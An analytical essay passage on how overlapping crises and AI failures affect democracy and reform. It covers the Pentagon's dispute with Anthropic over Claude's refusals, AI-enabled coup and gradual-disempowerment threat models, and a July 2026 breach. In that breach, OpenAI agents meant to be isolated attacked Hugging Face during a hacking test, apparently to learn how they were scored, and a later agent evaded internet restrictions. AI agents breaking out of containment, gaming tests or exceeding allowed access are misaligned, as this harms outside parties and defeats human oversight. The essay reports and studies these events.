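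On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree to the Pentagon's demands. If he refused, the Pentagon might declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet the needs of national defence. Presidents Trump and Biden had both used the act to boost supplies during Covid-19. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said that no government had ever used it to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service (Associated Press, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

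These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is indispensable and the other that it is too risky to keep. The Pentagon had reason for both views. "We need them and we need them now," an official told Axios, as quoted in Newsmax's *Hegseth Sets Deadline for Anthropic on AI Safeguards* (2026). Claude was then the only model in use for the military's most sensitive classified work.

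Both the Pentagon and Anthropic could make a democratic argument. Hegseth told Amodei that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses its planes, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not the head of a company that withholds it. The Pentagon also denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei had written in January that he mainly feared a drone army that one person or a few people could run without anyone else's cooperation, which is close to Davidson and colleagues' argument. A Boeing plane usually needs a pilot, who can refuse to fly it, so Hegseth's comparison doesn't address that fear.

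Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. American forces began striking Iran the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported that they used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to Financial Express' *Did US Military use Anthropic Claude AI in Iran strikes*. Trump had allowed about six months to phase Claude out, so this use may not have broken his order, but it suggests how dependent on Claude the military had become. A government can change suppliers over six months, but many wars and epidemics do their worst damage sooner.

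In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one of them was unlawful and had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

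On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law that Lin considered applies only to an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court held that the law behind this designation covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The court also accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had since resolved the refusals cited in the case, according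 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The company asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to decline, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The appeals ruling complicates the hope that AI will refuse to take part in a coup. Even a government that isn't plotting a coup may dislike this safeguard, because a model that can refuse unlawful orders may also refuse a lawful one by mistake. But a model that obeys every order its owner calls lawful would do nothing to prevent a coup.

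Competition weakens the safeguard further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies offer good enough models, and each has an 80% chance of refusing to help with an illegal order. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four refuse is only 41%, so the ruler has a 59% chance of finding a willing supplier. Competition also helps an honest government in an emergency, because no single company can extract concessions by threatening to withhold its model.

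Foreign customers have even less control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was concerned that users might be able to get around Fable 5's limits on certain cybersecurity tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers and began to restore access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Its other models stayed available, so most customers could probably switch. But a foreign health ministry that had built its epidemic response around Fable 5 would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks because of a dispute it had no part in.

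The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthopic ultimatum on guardrails* cites the legal publication Lawfare, which objected that a defence secretary and a chief executive were haggling over the terms of military AI when Congress should have been setting them. An AI incident during a war or pandemic would make this problem worse, because the government would need the AI more urgently and the legislature might not be sitting.

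### Choosing whom to blame

Dependence on a private system also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. In June 2026 Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). The Pentagon's targeting platform includes Claude, so the military may know more than Anthropic does, but the public knows less than either.

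When an AI system does harm, the cause may be a defect, an outside attacker, a careless instruction or a deliberately harmful one. All of these can produce the same wrong output, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from early evidence. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of an attack at 20% and the chance of a malfunction at 80%. They then discover that the system's logs are missing, which happens in 90% of attacks but also in 60% of malfunctions. The chance of an attack rises only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%, though television coverage would make the missing logs seem like much stronger evidence of an attack.

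Until there is better evidence of what caused an AI incident, a leader can choose the explanation that serves them best. They may prefer to blame an enemy, because an attack would justify emergency powers and a malfunction would raise the question of who bought the system. Leaders don't always do this. After the outages of November 2026, senior American officials gave accounts that didn't quite match, but they didn't claim an enemy was responsible.

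In 2004, Spain's government appeared to let politics influence whom it blamed for a terrorist attack. On 11 March, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA and kept doing so as evidence of Islamist involvement emerged. An ETA attack would have suited the governing party, which was known for its hard line against the group, while an Islamist attack would have drawn attention to its unpopular support for the war in Iraq. Police made their first arrests the day before the vote, crowds accused the government of lying, and the party lost an election it had expected to win.

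The Spanish case is encouraging because voters learned enough in three days to punish what many saw as a lie, though it's unclear how much of the swing came from anger over the false story and how much from anger over Iraq. Investigating an AI failure might also take much longer than three days. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. By June, French investigators suspected a Russian group, but a parliament that relied on the first explanation could have passed a new terrorism law by then.

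AI could also shorten the delay, because a well-designed system records every instruction and response, and most human officials don't keep such complete records. But the records may not help if only the government and its supplier can read them, since both may have something to hide.

### What fabricated media has been shown to do

Schwab (2026), in *A (Possible) Two-Prongued Kill Chain*, imagines a targeted disruption of the power grid that coincides with an AI-driven disinformation campaign at a time of political strain. Schwab presents this as a stress test and thinks a perfectly synchronised attack is fairly unlikely in any single year. Many people worry about AI-driven disinformation. In a summer 2025 survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, 57% were "very concerned" about deepfakes and other AI-made content in elections, and only 8% were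 very confident that they could tell real content from fake. The survey measures worry and confidence, so it can't show whether such content changes votes.

The best evidence from real elections suggests that deepfakes have so far had less effect than people feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that the makers of most of the others could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. The collection leaves out fakes that nobody detected, though the most influential ones would be the hardest to miss.

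A conversation with an AI may be more persuasive than a fake video. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk before the 2024 election with an AI model that argued for one of the two main candidates. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. These effects are large for political persuasion, and newer models may have larger ones. But the participants had agreed to talk with the AI, and a campaign's opponents may not.

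Fake content can also help politicians deny real evidence. A minister who has blamed the wrong culprit for a disaster, for example, could dismiss proof of the mistake as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, told Americans about real political scandals and then showed some of them the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments predate the spread of convincing AI video, so people may now trust video less.

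For public health, the closest measurements concern falsehoods made by people rather than AI. In *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021), Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States false claims about Covid-19 vaccines. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, seeing the claims lowered the share who still said so by about 6 percentage points in each country. Participants in that study had to look at the claims. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand combined experiments with data on what Facebook users had actually seen. They estimated that posts flagged as false by fact-checkers lowered intentions to get vaccinated by only 0.05 percentage points per user. Misleading stories that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered them by about 2.3 points,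 mainly because far more people saw them. One such story, which was widely shared, truthfully reported that a doctor had died after being vaccinated.

If that pattern holds, automated accounts could do more harm by spreading true but misleading reports than by inventing false ones. War and disease produce many alarming true stories, and overworked officials have less time to put them in context. Even a small effect could matter in a close election. But none of these studies took place during a war and an epidemic together, so the claim that such a crisis multiplies the effect is a guess.

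### Where AI has helped in a crisis

The Carnegie Endowment concludes that AI appears, on the surface, to have done little so far to protect or renew democracy. That is a fair summary of the field as a whole, but AI has measurably helped with some crisis tasks.

In summer 2020, Greece wanted to reopen to tourists but could test only a fraction of them for Covid-19. It used a machine-learning system called Eva to choose whom to test. Eva used recent results to estimate the risk for each type of traveller, by origin, age and sex, and reserved some tests for types with little data. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani et al., 2021) estimates that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. The same laboratory staff could therefore catch more cases, which a government needs when a second shock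 has used up its spare capacity.

Togo used AI to decide who should get emergency payments during the pandemic. The government had no complete record of who was poor, so it used machine learning to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) found that this wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9% to 35% more than a full register of households would have, which Togo lacked. AI was useful because records were missing, but governments still have good reason to keep them. The phone-based method also left out people without phones, who may be among the poorest.

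AI has a more modest record in disease surveillance. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system, picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Human editors at ProMED, an outbreak-reporting network, sent out a fuller alert the same night, so automation saved little time. Google Flu Trends, an earlier system, estimated flu levels from Google searches. In early 2013 it predicted more than twice the actual share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and colleagues, 2014). People search differently when the news frightens them, which could make such estimates unreliable in a compound crisis.

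In cyber defence, AI can find and repair flaws faster than most agencies could alone. In the August 2025 final of a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. Updating a live hospital network without breaking it is harder than repairing a planted flaw in a contest, as the hurried patching of November 2026 suggests. But an agency whose engineers have gone to war may have no other way to repair its systems.

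AI might also help people agree on difficult emergency measures. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had small groups in Britain discuss divisive political questions. An AI model read the members' opinions and drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest advantage in calm conditions. During a lockdown, an AI mediator can serve thousands of groups at once, but their discussions will achieve little unless the government takes some notice of the results.

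In Greece and Togo, AI distributed a scarce resource, and officials could compare its choices with an alternative. Neither system decided whether to close the border or who deserved help in principle. A government that uses AI this way can keep more of its normal services running, which weakens the case for postponing an election. The government also gets used to working with fewer people.

### Sudden seizure or slow loss?

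*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or an AI that seeks power. Citizens influence a state by voting, but also because it needs their taxes, their labour and their service as soldiers and police. If AI takes over that work, governments lose much of their reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content, and citizens lose most of their power to object.

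Elections might continue under these conditions. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and other systems would carry the laws out. Services might improve and crime might fall. But protests would achieve less, because the state would need less cooperation from people and could predict unrest.

Kulveit and colleagues' main comparison is with "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, depend less on taxing their citizens and, they argue, respond less to the public. The comparison supports them only partly. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make them less democratic, though other researchers dispute that result.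 Even oil states need human police, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

A compound crisis could speed up or slow down a state's shift from people to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to be one of the strongest incentives to hand work to AI, and war makes that competition urgent. But a long conventional war can increase a government's need for its people. In 1918, after relying on them as soldiers and workers for four years, Britain gave the vote in general elections to millions more men and, for the first time, to women. A war fought by conscripts might therefore slow citizens' loss of influence, while one fought mainly by autonomous drones would probably speed it up. An epidemic encourages automation by keeping staff at home, though managers may reverse the change afterwards, as YouTube partly did with content moderation.

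War could also interrupt AI development. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there could interrupt that progress within weeks. A government might then have to rehire people whose jobs it had automated, and they may no longer know how to do the work.

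A compound crisis in the next few years seems more likely to speed up the slow loss than to produce a sudden AI-enabled coup. The slow loss requires only existing software and understaffed offices, whereas a coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe requires machines that can do the work of soldiers, or an AI project whose leaders can keep superhuman capabilities to themselves. That judgement could change quickly if armies automate during a long war.

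The slow process can also make the sudden one easier. In the example of the ten commanders, the plotter doesn't care whether the army replaced eight of them in a week or over twenty years. Similarly, if an electoral commission never rehires the clerks it lost to the war, a later government that wants to falsify the register will have fewer people to persuade.

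## Would disorder help or hinder reform?

A crisis can also frighten a government into fixing the weakness that the crisis exposed. After losing 400,000 voters from its register, the country in the example might hire more clerks and test every software update before an election. Some economists and political scientists think reforms like these rarely happen without a crisis. The evidence supports this view for a few kinds of crisis, but a second crisis at the same time would make reform harder in several ways.

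### Why a crisis might bring reform

The best-known statement of the view that crises make reform possible is in the preface that the economist Milton Friedman added in 1982 to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962): "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change." Friedman thought that what governments do in a crisis depends on which ideas are already available, so people like him should develop alternatives and keep them in circulation until politicians needed them. He pointed out that Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election heavily and Ronald Reagan won easily in 1980 with essentially the same programme. Between the two elections, the United States had gone through the high inflation of the 1970s.

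According to Carolina Journal's *Video placing Milton Friedman's famous crisis comment in context*, the economist Edward Lopez argues that Friedman did not mean reform is impossible without a crisis. Lopez reads Friedman's word "only" generously, but the weaker claim is easier to defend.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that develop mostly separately. A "policy window" for new laws opens when a problem becomes urgent, somebody has a workable proposal and politicians are willing to act. The window may close within months, so advocates who start drafting a proposal after a disaster are often too late.

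A disaster that draws attention to a problem in this way is a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) limits the term to events that are sudden and uncommon, that cause or nearly cause harm, that affect a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. In March 1989, for example, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress, which had argued over liability for oil spills since the 1970s, passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. By Birkland's definition, an AI system that wrongly refused a few hundred benefit claims every week for years would not be a focusing event, though it might do more harm than a dramatic failure.

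Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen asked why a country would delay a reform that everyone prefers to the status quo. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), they describe two groups that both want the government to close a budget deficit but disagree about who should pay. Neither knows how badly the delay hurts the other, so each hopes to outlast it. In simplified form, a group gives in when

*c* > *hG*

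where *c* is what another month of delay costs the group, *h* is the chance that the other side gives in during that month, and *G* is what the group saves if the other side gives in first. Suppose the group that gives in pays 70 of a total cost of 100 and the other pays 30, so *G* is 40. If *h* is 10%, waiting a month brings an expected gain of 4. A group that loses 3 a month from the delay will hold out. If a crisis raises its loss to 6, it will give in.

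By this logic, a crisis can leave everyone better off. If each group lost 3 a month in a five-year stalemate, it would lose 180 in total. If a crisis doubled the monthly loss but ended the stalemate after a year, each group would lose only 72. Drazen and Vittorio Grilli concluded in 1993 that crises may be "welfare-enhancing and hence desirable", a line quoted in Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* But their argument assumes that both groups survive the crisis and can still make a deal, and that the reform they agree on is good.

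### What happened after past crises

Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found support for the theory only in extreme cases. Countries with extremely high inflation later performed better than countries with moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black market premium, the gap between the official exchange rate and the street rate. The tendency of extreme numbers to move back towards the average can't fully explain this, since it would still leave the worst cases behind the moderate ones. They found no such pattern for budget deficits, current account deficits or shrinking economies.

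Hyperinflation may be special because a government can't ignore it for long and the basic remedy, to stop printing money to pay its bills, is well known. Nobody has a remedy that simple for a faulty AI system used throughout a country's hospitals. Easterly and Drazen also suggest that foreign aid may partly explain their results, in which case the crisis helped only where foreign donors were willing to pay. A review published sixteen years later, also called *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2017), found that economists widely accepted the hypothesis that crises lead to reform but still did not fully understand how they do so.

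Some of the best evidence that hardship can help democracy comes from droughts. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, studied sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004. When rainfall was 10% lower, income per person fell by about 0.8%, and the country's democracy score on the 20-point Polity2 scale rose by about 0.15 points the following year. A temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.6% a year. Madagascar, for example, had a severe drought in 1990 and then moved to free elections.

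Their explanation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. People whose harvest has failed have less to lose by protesting. They also know that a ruler can take back a handout once the rains return, so they demand lasting changes such as elections. In countries where farming was a smaller part of the economy, low rainfall had no significant effect on income or democracy, which fits this account. But the result depends on which rainfall data are used. Measurements from ground stations alone show no significant effect of rainfall on income in these years, which Brückner and Ciccone attribute to a shortage of working stations after 1990.

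Drought gave these countries a chance to become democracies, but existing democracies don't need that chance. Brückner and Ciccone found that drought had no significant effect on whether democracies had coups or became autocracies, but they had only 255 yearly observations of democracies, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Storms made small island countries less democratic, perhaps because citizens came to depend on government relief.

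Financial crises seem to make agreement harder. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, compared politics in the five years before and after each crisis. The governing parties' vote share, which averaged 56%, was more than 6 percentage points lower after a banking crisis, and the opposition's was 8 points higher. The pattern included new governments that had replaced the old ones, so it was not only due to voters punishing whoever was in charge. Voters also moved towards the political extremes.

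Mian and colleagues think creditors and debtors may move further apart after a crisis. A bank that could easily forgive a loan in good years might fail if it did so in a bad one. In the Alesina–Drazen model, a crisis can therefore raise *G*, the saving from making the other side pay, as well as *c*, the monthly cost of delay. If *c* rises from 3 to 6 but *G* rises from 40 to 100, the expected gain from waiting is 10 a month and both groups hold out. Mian and colleagues admit that their evidence that crises block financial reform is less clear-cut than their evidence on polarisation.

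Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies since 1870. In *Going to extremes* (2016), they found that far-right parties increased their vote share by 30% on average after a financial crisis, so a party with 10% of the vote would rise to 13%. Ordinary recessions and severe economic shocks that were not financial had no such effect. An epidemic or an AI failure might therefore not have it either, unless it also caused a financial crisis. Most of the political effects faded within a decade, although parliaments kept their larger number of parties, according to Cohen-Setton in *Predictability political extremism*. A country that needs to fix its voter register before the next election could not wait that long.

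*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Onorato and colleagues, 2019) directly tested the link between financial crises and reform in 70 countries between 1973 and 2006, using seven measures of economic reform in areas such as trade, banking and electricity. Crises had no effect on reform in democracies. In autocracies, reforms went backwards in several sectors, which the paper attributes to rulers who feared being overthrown and protected powerful business interests. This can be reconciled with the drought study, because a ruler who fears being overthrown might offer elections to protesters while also protecting businessmen who could finance a coup from competition.

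### Reform for whom?

Researchers who study financial crises mostly count freer markets as reform. They score a country higher when it cuts tariffs, whether or not its citizens wanted the cut. For democracy, it matters who chose the change and whether voters can still reverse it.

Naomi Klein's *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) accepts much of Friedman's description of how crises work but condemns the practice it describes. Klein argues that governments and business interests use the public's disorientation after a disaster to push through policies that voters would otherwise reject. One of her examples is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. While much of the population was still living in other states, Louisiana took over most of the city's public schools, and private organisations eventually ran nearly all of them. The school district dismissed more than 7,000 employees. Friedman had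 written that the disaster was also an opportunity to reform the schools.

The new schools seem to have been better by the usual measures. The economists Douglas Harris and Matthew Larsen later estimated that the changes substantially raised test scores and graduation rates. Klein's objection to the process still stands, because residents living in a Houston motel had little say, and nobody knew at the time that the results would be good. Her broader claim is harder to defend, because voters don't always reject policies of this kind. They chose Reagan in 1980 and again in 1984.

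Mian and colleagues give a reason to expect the pattern Klein describes. If a divided legislature makes every policy harder to pass, the groups that still get their policies through will tend to be the best organised. Their example is large banks, which can lobby more easily than millions of separate mortgage holders. After an AI disaster, the best-organised groups would probably include the companies that make the systems. These companies would have lawyers and draft legislation ready within days, while voters wrongly removed from a register might not know about one another.

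### Would an AI warning shot work?

Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, an AI incident that does limited harm but shows that a worse one is possible. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against relying on this hope in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022).

In early 2021, Soares advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat Covid-19 as a practice run for AI. He thought that if they could not persuade governments to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic, they would not get coordination on AI. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as the ability to spread more easily, in order to study it. Few people had a financial stake in this research, whereas the economic pressure to develop AI quickly was enormous. By late 2022, Soares judged that the movement had achieved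 "approximately nothing".

People who replied to Soares's essay thought he was drawing too much from one case. One pointed out that governments had acted strongly after the September 2001 attacks, fixed the Y2K computer bug before it did much damage, secured Soviet nuclear material and tracked dangerous asteroids. Another person, drawing on experience in Britain during the pandemic, said policy was easy to influence. Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

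Soares's test looks slightly less bleak since May 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The pause fell far short of a global ban, came five years after the pandemic began, and owed much to the disputed theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. A warning shot can therefore have a delayed effect that depends on what people come to believe about its cause.

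The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 had a much faster effect. The budget of America's National Science Foundation tripled within two years, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. That is good evidence that a shock can prompt a government to act when forecasts have not. But the United States responded by racing to catch up. An AI incident that showed how powerful a rival's systems had become might likewise lead a government to spend more on building such systems than on controlling them.

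*Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* suggests that a useful warning has to be striking, sudden and surprising, and come early enough to act on. People also have to recognise it as a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several past warnings failed because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. Its author had spent years thinking about what it would mean for a computer to hold a conversation, and so was persuaded at once on seeing one do it. This is close to Friedman's view that the ideas have to come first.

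### The breach of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

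The breach was sudden and surprising, and it did limited harm, so it comes close to a textbook warning shot. These were some of the main responses over the next three months, along with one law that came before it:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois's AI audit law is signed | The state legislature |
| 23 July | House members unveil a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems | No effect unless Congress passes it |
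| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | OpenAI |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some of its riskier training | Anthropic |
| 25 September | By this date, OpenAI has announced a broader pause for its most capable models | OpenAI |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Any company that signed |
| 4 October | President Trump names Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" | The president |

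Biddle reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had also proposed halting advanced AI development. Most of this activity consisted of proposals and promises. The Los Angeles Times reported that Governor Gavin Newsom of California was still complaining of an "absence of federal regulations" in mid-November, and that the state had accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without safeguards. A state can take a company to court without waiting for a new law, but a judge can only enforce duties that already exist.

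The breach did not cause everything that followed it. Illinois's governor signed that state's law five days before the attack began. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, then signed a law in September 2025 that required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No AI disaster happened between the veto and the signing. These laws are direct evidence against the strong version of Friedman's claim, since legislators passed them without a crisis of this size.

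The company pauses are better evidence that the breach mattered, but they also had other causes. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the company's critical level of risk, which gave it a separate reason to slow down. The September pause followed another incident, in which an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. That incident suggests that one warning may not have been enough.

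The accord fits Friedman's weaker claim quite well. It provided for outside auditors, an idea that researchers had discussed for years and Illinois had just written into law, so the breach may have made the idea more urgent but did not create it. The accord also fits the Alesina–Drazen model. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so each would prefer the others to go first. Signing together spreads the burden, but because nobody can enforce the accord, each company can still hope to save money while the others comply.

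A better test would be whether bills introduced before July moved faster afterwards than similar bills on other subjects. Three months is too short for that test. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, took seventeen months. The slow start is therefore only weak evidence for Soares's view.

### What a second crisis changes

A war or an epidemic would make it harder for an AI incident to hold the public's attention. Biddle complains that in September 2026 politicians and the press were so absorbed by the prospect of rogue AI that they largely ignored the near miss with the Chinese ship. That may be slightly unfair, since many outlets covered the near miss. But the two stories competed for attention even though both were about AI. People would be less likely to notice an AI failure that coincided with a rising death toll from an epidemic or a battle, and under Birkland's theory, an incident that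 few people notice has little chance of leading to a law.

Disorder would also make it harder to agree on what went wrong. After the halt to air traffic in November 2026, officials changed their explanation several times, and four days later the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, said the root cause was still unclear. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how companies that did not yet know the cause could be sure it was not a cyberattack, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Cato Institute cites reports that automated social media accounts spread conspiracy theories blaming AI. During a war, the government could also classify the evidence.

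Uncertainty about blame makes a settlement less likely, because each side can hope the next inquiry will clear it. An AI company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to agree to new rules early, but it has a reason to wait if it thinks investigators might still blame an enemy or a hospital's own technicians.

A second crisis also strengthens the case for developing AI quickly. The Cato Institute argues that defenders need more advanced AI tools than attackers have, so frontier development must continue and heavy regulation would be dangerous. It points out that AI discovered a serious flaw in the programming language Java less than a month after the one in PHP. Google has warned that hackers can use AI to study a software update, work out what it fixed and build an attack against anyone who has not yet installed it. Delay therefore does harm, and would do more in a war with a capable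 enemy.

That is a good argument against a blanket ban on defensive AI, but a weaker one against audits or limits on how companies test their agents, because the Cato Institute doesn't show that these would slow the defenders much. Frontier development also produced the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If legislators treat every new danger as a reason to build faster, they will never reach a point at which they could decide to stop.

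The institutions that would have to pass the reform may be damaged too. A law on AI audits needs committee hearings, people who understand the technology and a majority that lasts until the final vote. A parliament that can't meet because of an epidemic, or whose experts have gone to the army, will struggle to write one. It may accept whatever draft the executive or an AI company provides. The Alesina–Drazen model leaves this problem out, because its groups can always carry out the deal once one of them gives in.

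Reform is still possible in a double crisis. In Britain, William Beveridge published his plan for a welfare state in 1942, and parliament passed a major education act in August 1944, while German flying bombs were falling on London. But parliament was still sitting, a coalition of the main parties was in office, and officials had worked on the plans for years. Most of Beveridge's proposals became law only after the war and an election. A country that had lost control of its voter register could not count on being able to hold one.

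### Should anyone hope for a crisis?

Someone who thinks crises are useful might still be tempted to welcome or even provoke one. If advanced AI could kill everyone, a smaller disaster that led to good laws could seem worth the harm.

Suppose a crisis raises the chance of a good reform from 20% to 30%. The crisis is worth having only if the reform's benefit is more than ten times the harm the crisis does. For someone who expects human extinction without reform, it might well be. But the crisis could also start an arms race or bring a government that rules by decree, which would be disasters on a similar scale. If it also raises the chance of such an outcome by 10 percentage points, and that outcome is as bad as the reform is good, the two effects cancel out and only the harm of the crisis itself is left. Higher stakes increase both effects, and the evidence from past crises is too mixed to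 show which would be larger.

Nobody can reliably choose the size of a crisis either. The breach of Hugging Face began as a test that was meant to stay contained. Someone trying to cause a small AI disaster would be relying on the same kind of control that failed in that test, and during a war or an epidemic, even a small failure could spread much further than intended.

Provoking a crisis can also destroy a reform that was about to happen. On 13 March 1881, Tsar Alexander II of Russia approved a modest plan to let elected representatives advise on new laws. Revolutionaries who wanted a much larger change killed him with a bomb the same day. His son, Alexander III, dropped the plan, which might have failed anyway. That summer he issued emergency regulations that let officials banish people without trial. They were supposed to last three years, but the government kept renewing them until the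 monarchy fell in 1917.

Provoking a disaster to win reform is also open to a moral objection, whether or not it works. The people who would die have not agreed to die for somebody else's law. A reformer who deceives the public into fear also denies voters the chance to judge the proposal on honest information, which undermines the democracy the reform is meant to protect. If the deception came to light, opponents could use it to discredit every later warning, including the true ones.

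There is little reason even to hope for a crisis, let alone cause one. A person can be glad that Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and still wish the spill hadn't happened. Friedman's practical advice was to have good proposals ready, and *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar case for AI, including for incidents whose meaning is unclear. Preparing proposals is useful if a crisis comes and may be useful if it doesn't, as the laws in California and Illinois suggest.

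## What would help democratic institutions withstand overlapping shocks?

Some safeguards cost very little, such as keeping a dated copy of the electoral register offline. If the electoral commission in the example had done this, it could probably have restored most of the 400,000 missing voters within days. Other safeguards cost billions, and a few could make matters worse by giving a government powers it can misuse.

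### Emergency powers that run out

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless parliament extends it. *Parliamentary oversight of governments' response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiru, 2023) reviewed research on 31 democracies and found sunset clauses in the pandemic laws of 13. Emergency powers often outlast emergencies, and sunset clauses address this problem and take almost no resources to adopt. But the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, warns that governments can keep extending the laws.

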